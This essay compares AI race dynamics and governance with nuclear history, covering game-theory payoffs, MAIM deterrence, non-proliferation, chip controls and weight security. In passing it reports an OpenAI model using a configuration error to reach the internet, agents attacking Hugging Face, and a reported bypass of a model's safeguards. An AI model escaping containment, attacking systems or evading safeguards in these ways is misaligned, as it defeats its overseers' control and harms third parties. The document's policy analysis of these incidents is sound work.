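For AI, how much the winner gains matters most. The first country to build a system far more capable than people might be able to dominate all the others permanently. In that case, the payoff from racing alone is 4 or much higher, and rivals have no later rounds in which to punish the winner. If rivals can copy each advance within months, the payoff is considerably lower.

The danger of the race itself can also change the choice. Suppose that whenever anyone races, both powers bear an expected loss of 2, because an AI system that escapes its makers would harm everybody. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is then worth 2, mutual racing −1 and restraining alone −2, and restraint is again better when p is above one half. A shared danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which an agreement could hold, but stopping alone would still be unwise. The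 danger changes the game only for governments that believe in it.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, adds a gap in capability between the two powers to the symmetrical game. The leader may then pause while the laggard sprints to catch up, an outcome that the symmetrical game leaves out. In the preprint's model, that outcome disappears if the laggard fears a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips.

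### The Baruch Plan and the missile gap

The two sides in a real arms race seldom have the same amount to gain or lose. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for nuclear control to the United Nations. He had taken an earlier scheme for international ownership and added penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that governments ban and destroy all atomic bombs first and set up controls afterwards. Each government was asking the other to risk restraining itself alone.

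The Americans had fewer than a dozen bombs, but they could make more, and on 1 July 1946 they exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. That month Truman told Baruch that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and Soviet physicists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946. Within a week the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no effect without Soviet consent.

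The Baruch Plan gave Stalin very little reason to stop building a bomb, because mutual restraint on its terms benefited him much less than Truman. The Soviet Union would have had to end its programme and admit foreign inspectors, which it also resisted for other reasons. The United States would have kept its bombs for some years and its knowledge of how to build them permanently. A fairer plan would probably have failed too, since Stalin had committed himself to the bomb so early.

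The missile gap was a different kind of failure, because most of the Soviet missiles the Americans feared did not exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the gap. By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

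The United States still deployed about a thousand intercontinental missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that it would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known in 1961 what the Soviet Union was planning. This is roughly what happens in a stag hunt when one side greatly underestimates the chance that the other will cooperate. Better information would have helped, but Khrushchev did not want to supply it because his boasts concealed how weak he was. Governments that are behind in AI may have the same motive to exaggerate their strength, and companies that want public money or lighter regulation have a motive to exaggerate a rival's.

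### The test moratorium

In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors. Each had just finished a large series of tests, so they gave up little at first by pausing, and public alarm about fallout made the pause popular. It lasted almost three years, even though France, which had not agreed to it, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

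The moratorium weakened before it ended. Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. During the Berlin crisis of August 1961, Khrushchev announced that Soviet tests would resume, and the first followed within two days. The Soviet Union carried out more than fifty tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

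Everyone could see the Soviet tests, but nobody outside had seen the preparations, which must have taken months. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet explosion, but was not ready to test in the atmosphere until the following April. Kennedy said in 1962 that his country should never again accept a moratorium without inspection. He objected to the United States being left to restrain itself alone, even briefly. An informal pause in AI training would be even easier to exploit, because a company could prepare its next training run during the pause, and outsiders would struggle to detect even the run itself.

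Still, three rivals kept to a limit for nearly three tense years without any legal obligation, which is more than the prisoner's dilemma would predict. The partial test ban followed in 1963. According to The New Indian Express, it covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, and left out underground tests because they were hard to detect that way. Since underground tests were allowed, neither side could gain much by cheating, and neither gave up its weapons programme.

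### Vulnerability and détente

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles. Each country could now destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, so more missiles added little. The two governments began formal talks on strategic arms in November 1969. In May 1972 they froze the number of their missile launchers and, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited each side to two sites for shooting missiles down.

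The limit on defences mattered because a country with good enough defences might hope to strike first and survive retaliation from the other side's remaining weapons. By agreeing to stay vulnerable, the two powers reduced what either could gain by racing alone, which made the freeze on launchers easier to keep.

Ferguson, who bases his case for détente on this period, argues that the Soviets were not ready to discuss arms limitation until they had caught up. This fits 1946 and 1972, but not 1963, when the Soviet Union signed the test ban while still far behind in missiles. By then it could destroy some American cities, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both governments. Rivals' vulnerability to each other probably matters more than equality in weapons, at least for a narrow agreement.

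Détente also shows that attempts to agree on a limit can fail when the limit would end one side's lead. In 1970 the United States began to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile, which the Soviet Union had not yet tested. The American lead prevented an agreement to limit these weapons, and because the 1972 agreement counted launchers, the United States could go on adding warheads. But the lead was too short to be worth much. The Soviet Union began to deploy its own in the mid-1970s, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the 1972 agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of these weapons more carefully a few years earlier.

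A lead does not always have this effect. In 1963 McNamara recommended the test ban to the Senate partly because it would help prolong American superiority. A leader may gladly sign a limit that preserves its advantage, but this gives those who are behind a reason to stay out. China, a year away from its first bomb, denounced the test ban and refused to sign.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that something like nuclear deterrence could restrain a race to build AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field. They expect a great power to fear for its survival if a rival is about to build such a system, and to stop the rival, first with cyberattacks on its data centres and, if necessary, with physical attacks. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In the game,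 racing alone would no longer yield 4, because the other side would stop the racer before it finished.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. First, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. Second, if so, China will attack and delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 per cent.

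The first claim may overstate what the winner would gain. Even a superintelligent system might not be able to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and China would not be powerless if it could still destroy American cities. China might also fail to see the danger in time, because many influential people there doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

The second claim is harder to defend. A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could enlarge its training runs in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, as NATO deters Russian aircraft without saying exactly when it would shoot one down, and that China could begin with small acts of sabotage to show where its limits were. This seems right about cyberattacks, which are already common, but less convincing about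 missiles. MAIM would require a government to attack a nuclear power in peacetime because of a forecast, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Governments have had to decide before whether to attack a rival's weapons programme. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials hinted at an attack in 1969, but neither country attacked. Israel bombed nuclear programmes in Iraq and Syria, neither of which had nuclear weapons. These cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest that governments attack a rival's programme when the rival cannot retaliate strongly.

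MAIM would also need odd policies to be stable. Delaney notes that its supporters might want to build data centres far from towns, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and keep their cybersecurity below the highest level, so that rivals could see inside. That would also make it easier to steal a dangerous model. If an agreement let each side check that the other was not racing, neither would need sabotage for reassurance.

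### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson fears a different kind of attack. He compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and argues that an insecure China might act before its position gets worse. It might claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. China could do this without invading Taiwan, where one company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips.

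The Soviets waited to negotiate until they had caught up, but Ferguson argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and therefore exposed. He wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to keep models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos from spreading, and American companies to bind themselves to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

This is a better explanation of why China should want an agreement than of why the United States should. Ferguson argues that the United States should want one because its power is overstretched. The war with Iran has used up munitions that will take many months to replace, and the government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024. A costly race is a poor choice for such a country, especially if it frightens China into acting over Taiwan.

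Ferguson's nuclear parallel may overstate how long the American advantage will last. The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but he cites Anthropic's estimate that open-source models and foreign programmes will match Mythos within six to 18 months. If that is typical, racing alone gives only a short lead, and the American position is closer to its lead in multiple warheads in 1972 than to its atomic monopoly in 1945.

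### The calls to slow down in 2026

Frontier AI companies are also in a race, and in July 2026, 1,171 of their employees, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They feared that AI that automates AI research could improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one.

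On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He expressed hope that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with China. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

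The speed of this response suggests that the companies believe they are in a stag hunt, or at least want others to think so. But they can agree in public without giving anything up. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, describe the continuing competition, including the record stock market flotations that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing, though OpenAI has postponed its own beyond this year. An agreement between companies to slow down might also break competition law, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver.

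Some companies have paused training on their own. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

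Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's behaviour. It is also testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the next generation. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports both measures. Both pauses are short, and Anthropic set the terms itself. They show that a company can stop on its own for a few weeks to fix problems, a much smaller concession than accepting a limit on how capable its models may become.

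Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he also asks Congress to make such rules compulsory. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, and the government could block training or release. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. No new law had followed by early December (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

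Critics doubt the motives behind Amodei's plan. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls it "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb regulatory costs that small ones cannot. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a similar charge. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers the charge, but a newcomer who wanted to catch up would still have to meet them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects instead to Anthropic's conduct, arguing that by racing in order to set a good example, it induces others to race as well.

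### The American lead

The US government sees the race differently from the companies. On 13 September President Trump said, "Whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, after he and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit to discuss AI risks, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his estimate that the United States led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half or two, and his reason for not sharing more: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." In November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

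If the winner really takes everything and the lead is safe, refusing a limit is reasonable. Trump's remarks imply a payoff of 4 or more for racing alone, and China can infer from them what to expect, which lowers China's p.

Amodei wants to slow down and keep the lead by tightening controls on chips for China and preventing Chinese companies from copying American models. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his September essay a "Cold War manual". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei seeks. China's response to the 1963 test ban suggests that a government is likely to stay out of an agreement it sees as a way to keep it behind, whatever it thinks of the danger.

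The American lead may, however, allow the United States to slow down without any agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American work. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already proved, and sometimes steal. On this analysis, they would also slow down if American laboratories did, so limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Restraining alone would then have a payoff above 0, and the United States would need less confidence in China before restraint made sense.

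These estimates are uncertain and about half as large as Trump's. If they are roughly right, Anthropic's six-week delay is about a fifth of the present gap, even before counting its effect on Chinese followers. ChinaTalk finds that withholding finished models from the public would protect the lead best, because China would have less to copy. But this would not slow the growth of capabilities inside the laboratories, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had not been released to anyone.

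## Stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed more readily on keeping nuclear weapons from other countries than on limiting their own. Neither wanted more governments to have the bomb, and the Soviet Union especially feared a West German one. This shared interest led to a treaty, a body of inspectors and export rules, together usually called the non-proliferation regime. Most plans to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading copy some part of it.

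### From ownership to inspection

The scheme that Baruch adapted in 1946 relied on ownership. Dean Acheson, the American under-secretary of state, had asked five consultants led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, to work out how the world could control atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb, taught the others the physics. The group rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would run their own nuclear plants, promise not to build bombs and admit inspectors. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess how a government meant to use the plant.

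The Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making bomb material. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. Running a national enrichment plant would itself be a breach, so inspectors who found one would not have to establish what it was for. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants across many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, other countries would have plants on theirs, and they would have some warning before it had bombs.

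Nobody tried this scheme because the Baruch Plan failed. Under Atoms for Peace, countries would instead own reactors and the IAEA would inspect them, which was close to the arrangement that Lilienthal's group had thought unworkable. Eisenhower also wanted the nuclear powers to contribute uranium to a bank from which the agency would supply everyone else. The bank achieved little, but the IAEA still has its two original tasks, which are to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose.

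Sharing nuclear technology for peaceful use can conflict with stopping the spread of weapons. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful explosion.

### The treaty and its inspectors

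By 1974, the NPT had been in force for four years, but India had refused to sign it. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two countries began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965 and opened the treaty for signature in 1968. The treaty is short.

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to hand nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear state make them.
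- Under Article II the other members promise not to make or acquire them.
- Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also forbids every member to export such material, or equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards apply there.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy and asks members to help one another with it. Article V promised the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, an idea that soon died.
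- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, without a date.
- Article VII leaves groups of countries free to set up nuclear-free regions, and Article VIII provides for a review every five years.
- Article IX reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had exploded a device before 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China.
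- Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a vague promise of disarmament. They probably gained more from one another's restraint, because each could rely on the inspectors to watch its neighbours.

The IAEA cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so it tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need for one bomb after allowing for waste. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of separated plutonium within about a month, because a government could turn it into a bomb within weeks.

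Critics think the threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6. Inspectors also cannot rely on book-keeping alone at large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent measurement error comes to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Still, the regime has a threshold, derived from physics, at which somebody must raise the alarm.

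### Supplier controls after 1974

India's test persuaded the main exporters that Article III was too loose. Seven governments, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part although it had not joined the NPT. In 1978 the enlarged group published guidelines in which it required safeguards on a list of exports and called for restraint in selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. France gave up plans to sell separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, largely under American pressure.

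Pakistan instead used designs for enrichment centrifuges that A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took home in the mid-1970s. His agents bought parts from European firms, often choosing components too ordinary to appear on any export-control list. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The suppliers added many dual-use goods to their lists in 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had built a secret bomb programme largely with imported equipment.

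Governments also made exceptions for partners. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed Pakistan's help to arm Afghan fighters against the Soviet army. In 2008 the United States persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to allow civilian nuclear trade with India, which had still not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How much the regime achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today: the five recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is far fewer than well-informed people expected, though it does not prove Kennedy wrong, because he was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread failed.

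McNamara's forecast from the same period is more useful because he named countries. According to Asterisk, he expected that eight more might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as costs fell. Half of the eight eventually built it, although South Africa later dismantled its six bombs. So McNamara was a fair judge of which countries were tempted, but the wave of later entrants he thought possible never came.

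It is hard to measure how much the NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, since governments that did not want the bomb had little reason not to join. The treaty's effect should be clearest among governments that did want it, but alliances seem to have mattered more in those cases. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but continued the work in secret, stopping only when American officials threatened the alliance and the financing of its power stations. Taiwan also promised to end its programme but then resumed it, until the United States made it close a research reactor in 1988. Both depended on American protection. North Korea depended on China, which never pressed it hard enough to make it give up its programme.

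The treaty complemented American pressure, however. Officials who wanted an ally to stop pursuing nuclear weapons could ask it to ratify the NPT and admit inspectors, which made a vague demand specific and reassured the ally's neighbours.

Inspectors also failed in Iraq, an NPT member. The IAEA visited its declared sites regularly while Iraqi engineers enriched uranium elsewhere. After 1991 the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared work, and many members have accepted them. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where their samples showed in 1992 that the government had separated more plutonium than it admitted. But other countries could not agree on a response strong enough to stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

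The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, like those of 2015 and 2022. The treaty's obligations still apply, but members without nuclear weapons have long complained that the five recognised nuclear powers ignore Article VI, which commits them to pursue disarmament negotiations. The treaty depends on the consent of the members without nuclear weapons, so it cannot last indefinitely if their complaint goes unanswered.

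### An agency and a treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most detailed AI counterpart. Belfield starts with national rules under which developers would notify their government before any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and later obtain approval. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the rules, monitor compliance and share the benefits of AI. He takes this combination of oversight and benefit-sharing directly from the IAEA's statute. Belfield's agency would look at individual firms and data centres, whereas Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international body that would certify whole jurisdictions.

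Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on Article III of the NPT, would put pressure on countries to meet the agency's standards. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that fell short, though a country that later complied could buy again. Belfield thinks this would work because few firms make the chips and each generation goes out of date too quickly to be worth stockpiling. Many steps in making AI chips are carried out by only one to three firms, whereas every dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agreement would not affect most chip trade, since it would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips.

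Belfield expects the agency would probably have to begin without China. That departs substantially from the nuclear model, because the NPT included both superpowers, and each restrained its own allies. A club of American allies that withholds chips from China would look more like CoCom, the Western committee that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom slowed its targets but gave them no reason to cooperate. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the present controls do not.

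Those controls are already a form of non-proliferation. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands have added their own restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the policy to most of the world and to the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May.

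*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) proposes a looser arrangement called "NPT+". A few leading powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on how to use it, and compensate other countries, perhaps by letting them use the models over the internet without possessing them. The leading powers would be much easier to recruit because they would not have to open their laboratories to inspectors. They would also have less reason to cheat, because the tenth country to acquire a technology changes the balance of power far less than the first.

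Emery-Xu and colleagues expect three problems. Excluded countries, and firms that want to sell to them, will try to weaken the rules. Powerful states will overlook breaches by their friends, as the United States did with Pakistan. Monitoring AI will probably be harder than monitoring nuclear technology, except perhaps for chips. Commercial pressure has already had some effect. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which the controls had barred, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds.

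NPT+ would also do little about dangers that arise inside the leading laboratories. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July belonged to an American company that would be a member of any such club. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept this, and think non-proliferation is enough only if developers' incentive to take risks falls as the technology matures. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes much further. It proposes an international halt to the creation of superintelligence and cites the NPT among its precedents. The NPT is a weak precedent for a halt, because it let the leading powers keep their weapons.

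### Deciding which capabilities are dangerous

A non-proliferation rule for AI needs a measurable threshold like the 8 kilograms. Regulators have mostly used the computing power that goes into training. Belfield admits that regulating capabilities would be more direct. But a limit on computing power applies before training, while developers often discover capabilities only afterwards, when someone may already have stolen the model.

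He also expects governments to raise the limit over time so that it covers only a few frontier models. That keeps the burden on industry low but doesn't suit non-proliferation. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing power, so a model that could help make a pathogen may fall below the limit and still be just as dangerous.

The alternative is to test the model. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments agreed to work towards defining capabilities that would pose severe risks, and sixteen companies promised to publish their own policies. Under the framework OpenAI revised in 2025, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it could give people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to create a new and highly dangerous one. For cyberattacks, "High" includes automating whole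 operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and "Critical" includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

These definitions are closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but somebody has to decide how much help is "meaningful". At present, the company that wants to sell the model usually decides first, whereas the IAEA does not let a government choose its own "significant quantity" of nuclear material.

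The case for denying access is also stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for step-by-step help with a dangerous pathogen, but people who defend computer networks need to find the same flaws as attackers. If a rule keeps a strong cyber model from everyone, defenders can't use it to fix those flaws before somebody else builds a similar model.

### Plutonium and model weights

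A reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces for a day. India's Canadian reactor had a capacity of 40 megawatts, so if it ran 60 per cent of the time, it would make nearly 9 kilograms a year, or about one significant quantity. Workers then had to separate the plutonium chemically from highly radioactive fuel. A second bomb would need another year's production, however much the engineers had learned from the first.

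A model's weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second could transfer it in a little over 13 minutes.

Copying also defeats the kind of accounting that nuclear safeguards rely on. Stealing plutonium reduces the remaining stock, but copying a model leaves the original intact, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft. Nuclear transfers are also bulky, and Klyman and Piliero point out that intelligence agencies can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders.

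The thief does need chips to run the model. One terabyte of weights would fill 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would hold it. Many companies and some criminal groups could obtain those. Running thousands of copies at once would take far more hardware, so chip controls can limit how widely a government uses a stolen model. They will not stop a small group that needs only one copy.

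Stopping the spread of AI models therefore depends mainly on preventing the theft of their weights, whereas nuclear non-proliferation relies on both safeguards and export rules. A company can restrict how fast data leaves the machines that hold its weights. At 10 megabits a second, the same file would take more than nine days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. In 2024 Belfield reported that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.

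### The June 2026 directive

A government can still control who uses a model as long as the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the United States tried to do this in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme, under which developers would show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter required the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic.

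The two products share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government of a way round those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at short notice, so by midnight it had disabled both products for everyone.

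Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security notes that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on two powers in this case. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, under an existing regulation, lets Commerce require a licence where goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

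Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found this authority plausible, though he thought the facts murky. Others were more doubtful. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The letter also treated use of the model as an export, although Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights or source code.

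The government's best reply is that Chinese laboratories already train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, so some of the technology does leave the country. But Harvard Law Review also observes that engineers can, with much work, reconstruct source code from the finished program, yet the rules do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export. The case for control is stronger as a policy argument than as an interpretation of the existing rules, and Congress was already considering a bill to extend them to remote access.

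A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later Commerce allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and "their foreign national employees", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

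OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a gentler version of the same process. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that the White House, rather than Commerce, asked the company to limit the release, and that officials and OpenAI regarded the model as equal to Mythos. OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing the model only to a small group of partners, whom the government approved "customer by customer". The company called this a temporary step before a general release within weeks. TechCentral reports that Altman did not object to long safety tests but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

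R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The directive is a partial counterexample, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the government closed it within seven hours. But this cut off everyone, including Americans who wanted to repair their own software. If Anthropic was right that other models had similar weaknesses, the directive also did little to hinder attackers. A nuclear exporter knows in advance which goods need a licence, but Anthropic learned the rule on the afternoon it took effect. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that every developer would know the limit.

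### Diffusion and its defenders

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in AI Frontiers, doubt that any such system can hold for long. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if it controls something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips meet that condition less well than uranium and plutonium did, because smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China and Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. If openly available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the newest chips will not achieve much.

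They add that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable by degrees. This partly favours controls on AI, because an embargo that stops only half the chips still halves the buyer's computing power, whereas letting even one bomb through is a disaster. But for a capability such as help with a pathogen, more skill may hardly matter beyond a certain point, and a control that only slows the spread will eventually fail to stop people from reaching that point.

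Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can delay proliferation, and ask what governments will do with the time. Defenders could use a year's delay to repair software, improve disease surveillance or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Delay is a more modest aim than the NPT's, which was to permanently limit the number of nuclear states, but it fits the evidence on how quickly others catch up.

Klyman and Piliero would put more effort into limiting what governments do with AI than into limiting who has it. They cite the promise that Presidents Obama and Xi made in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, although neither could stop the other from acquiring the ability to do so. American officials later accused China of breaking that promise. Such pledges also do not bind terrorists or criminals, who are the main reason to worry about the spread of biological capabilities.

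Another objection is that rich countries would hoard the benefits. Indian officials have called the NPT "nuclear apartheid", and an AI version of the treaty would cover a technology with far more civilian uses. Emery-Xu and colleagues see no way to avoid a division between haves and have-nots if only a few countries hold the most advanced models. Belfield expects resentment from large buyers of chips, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

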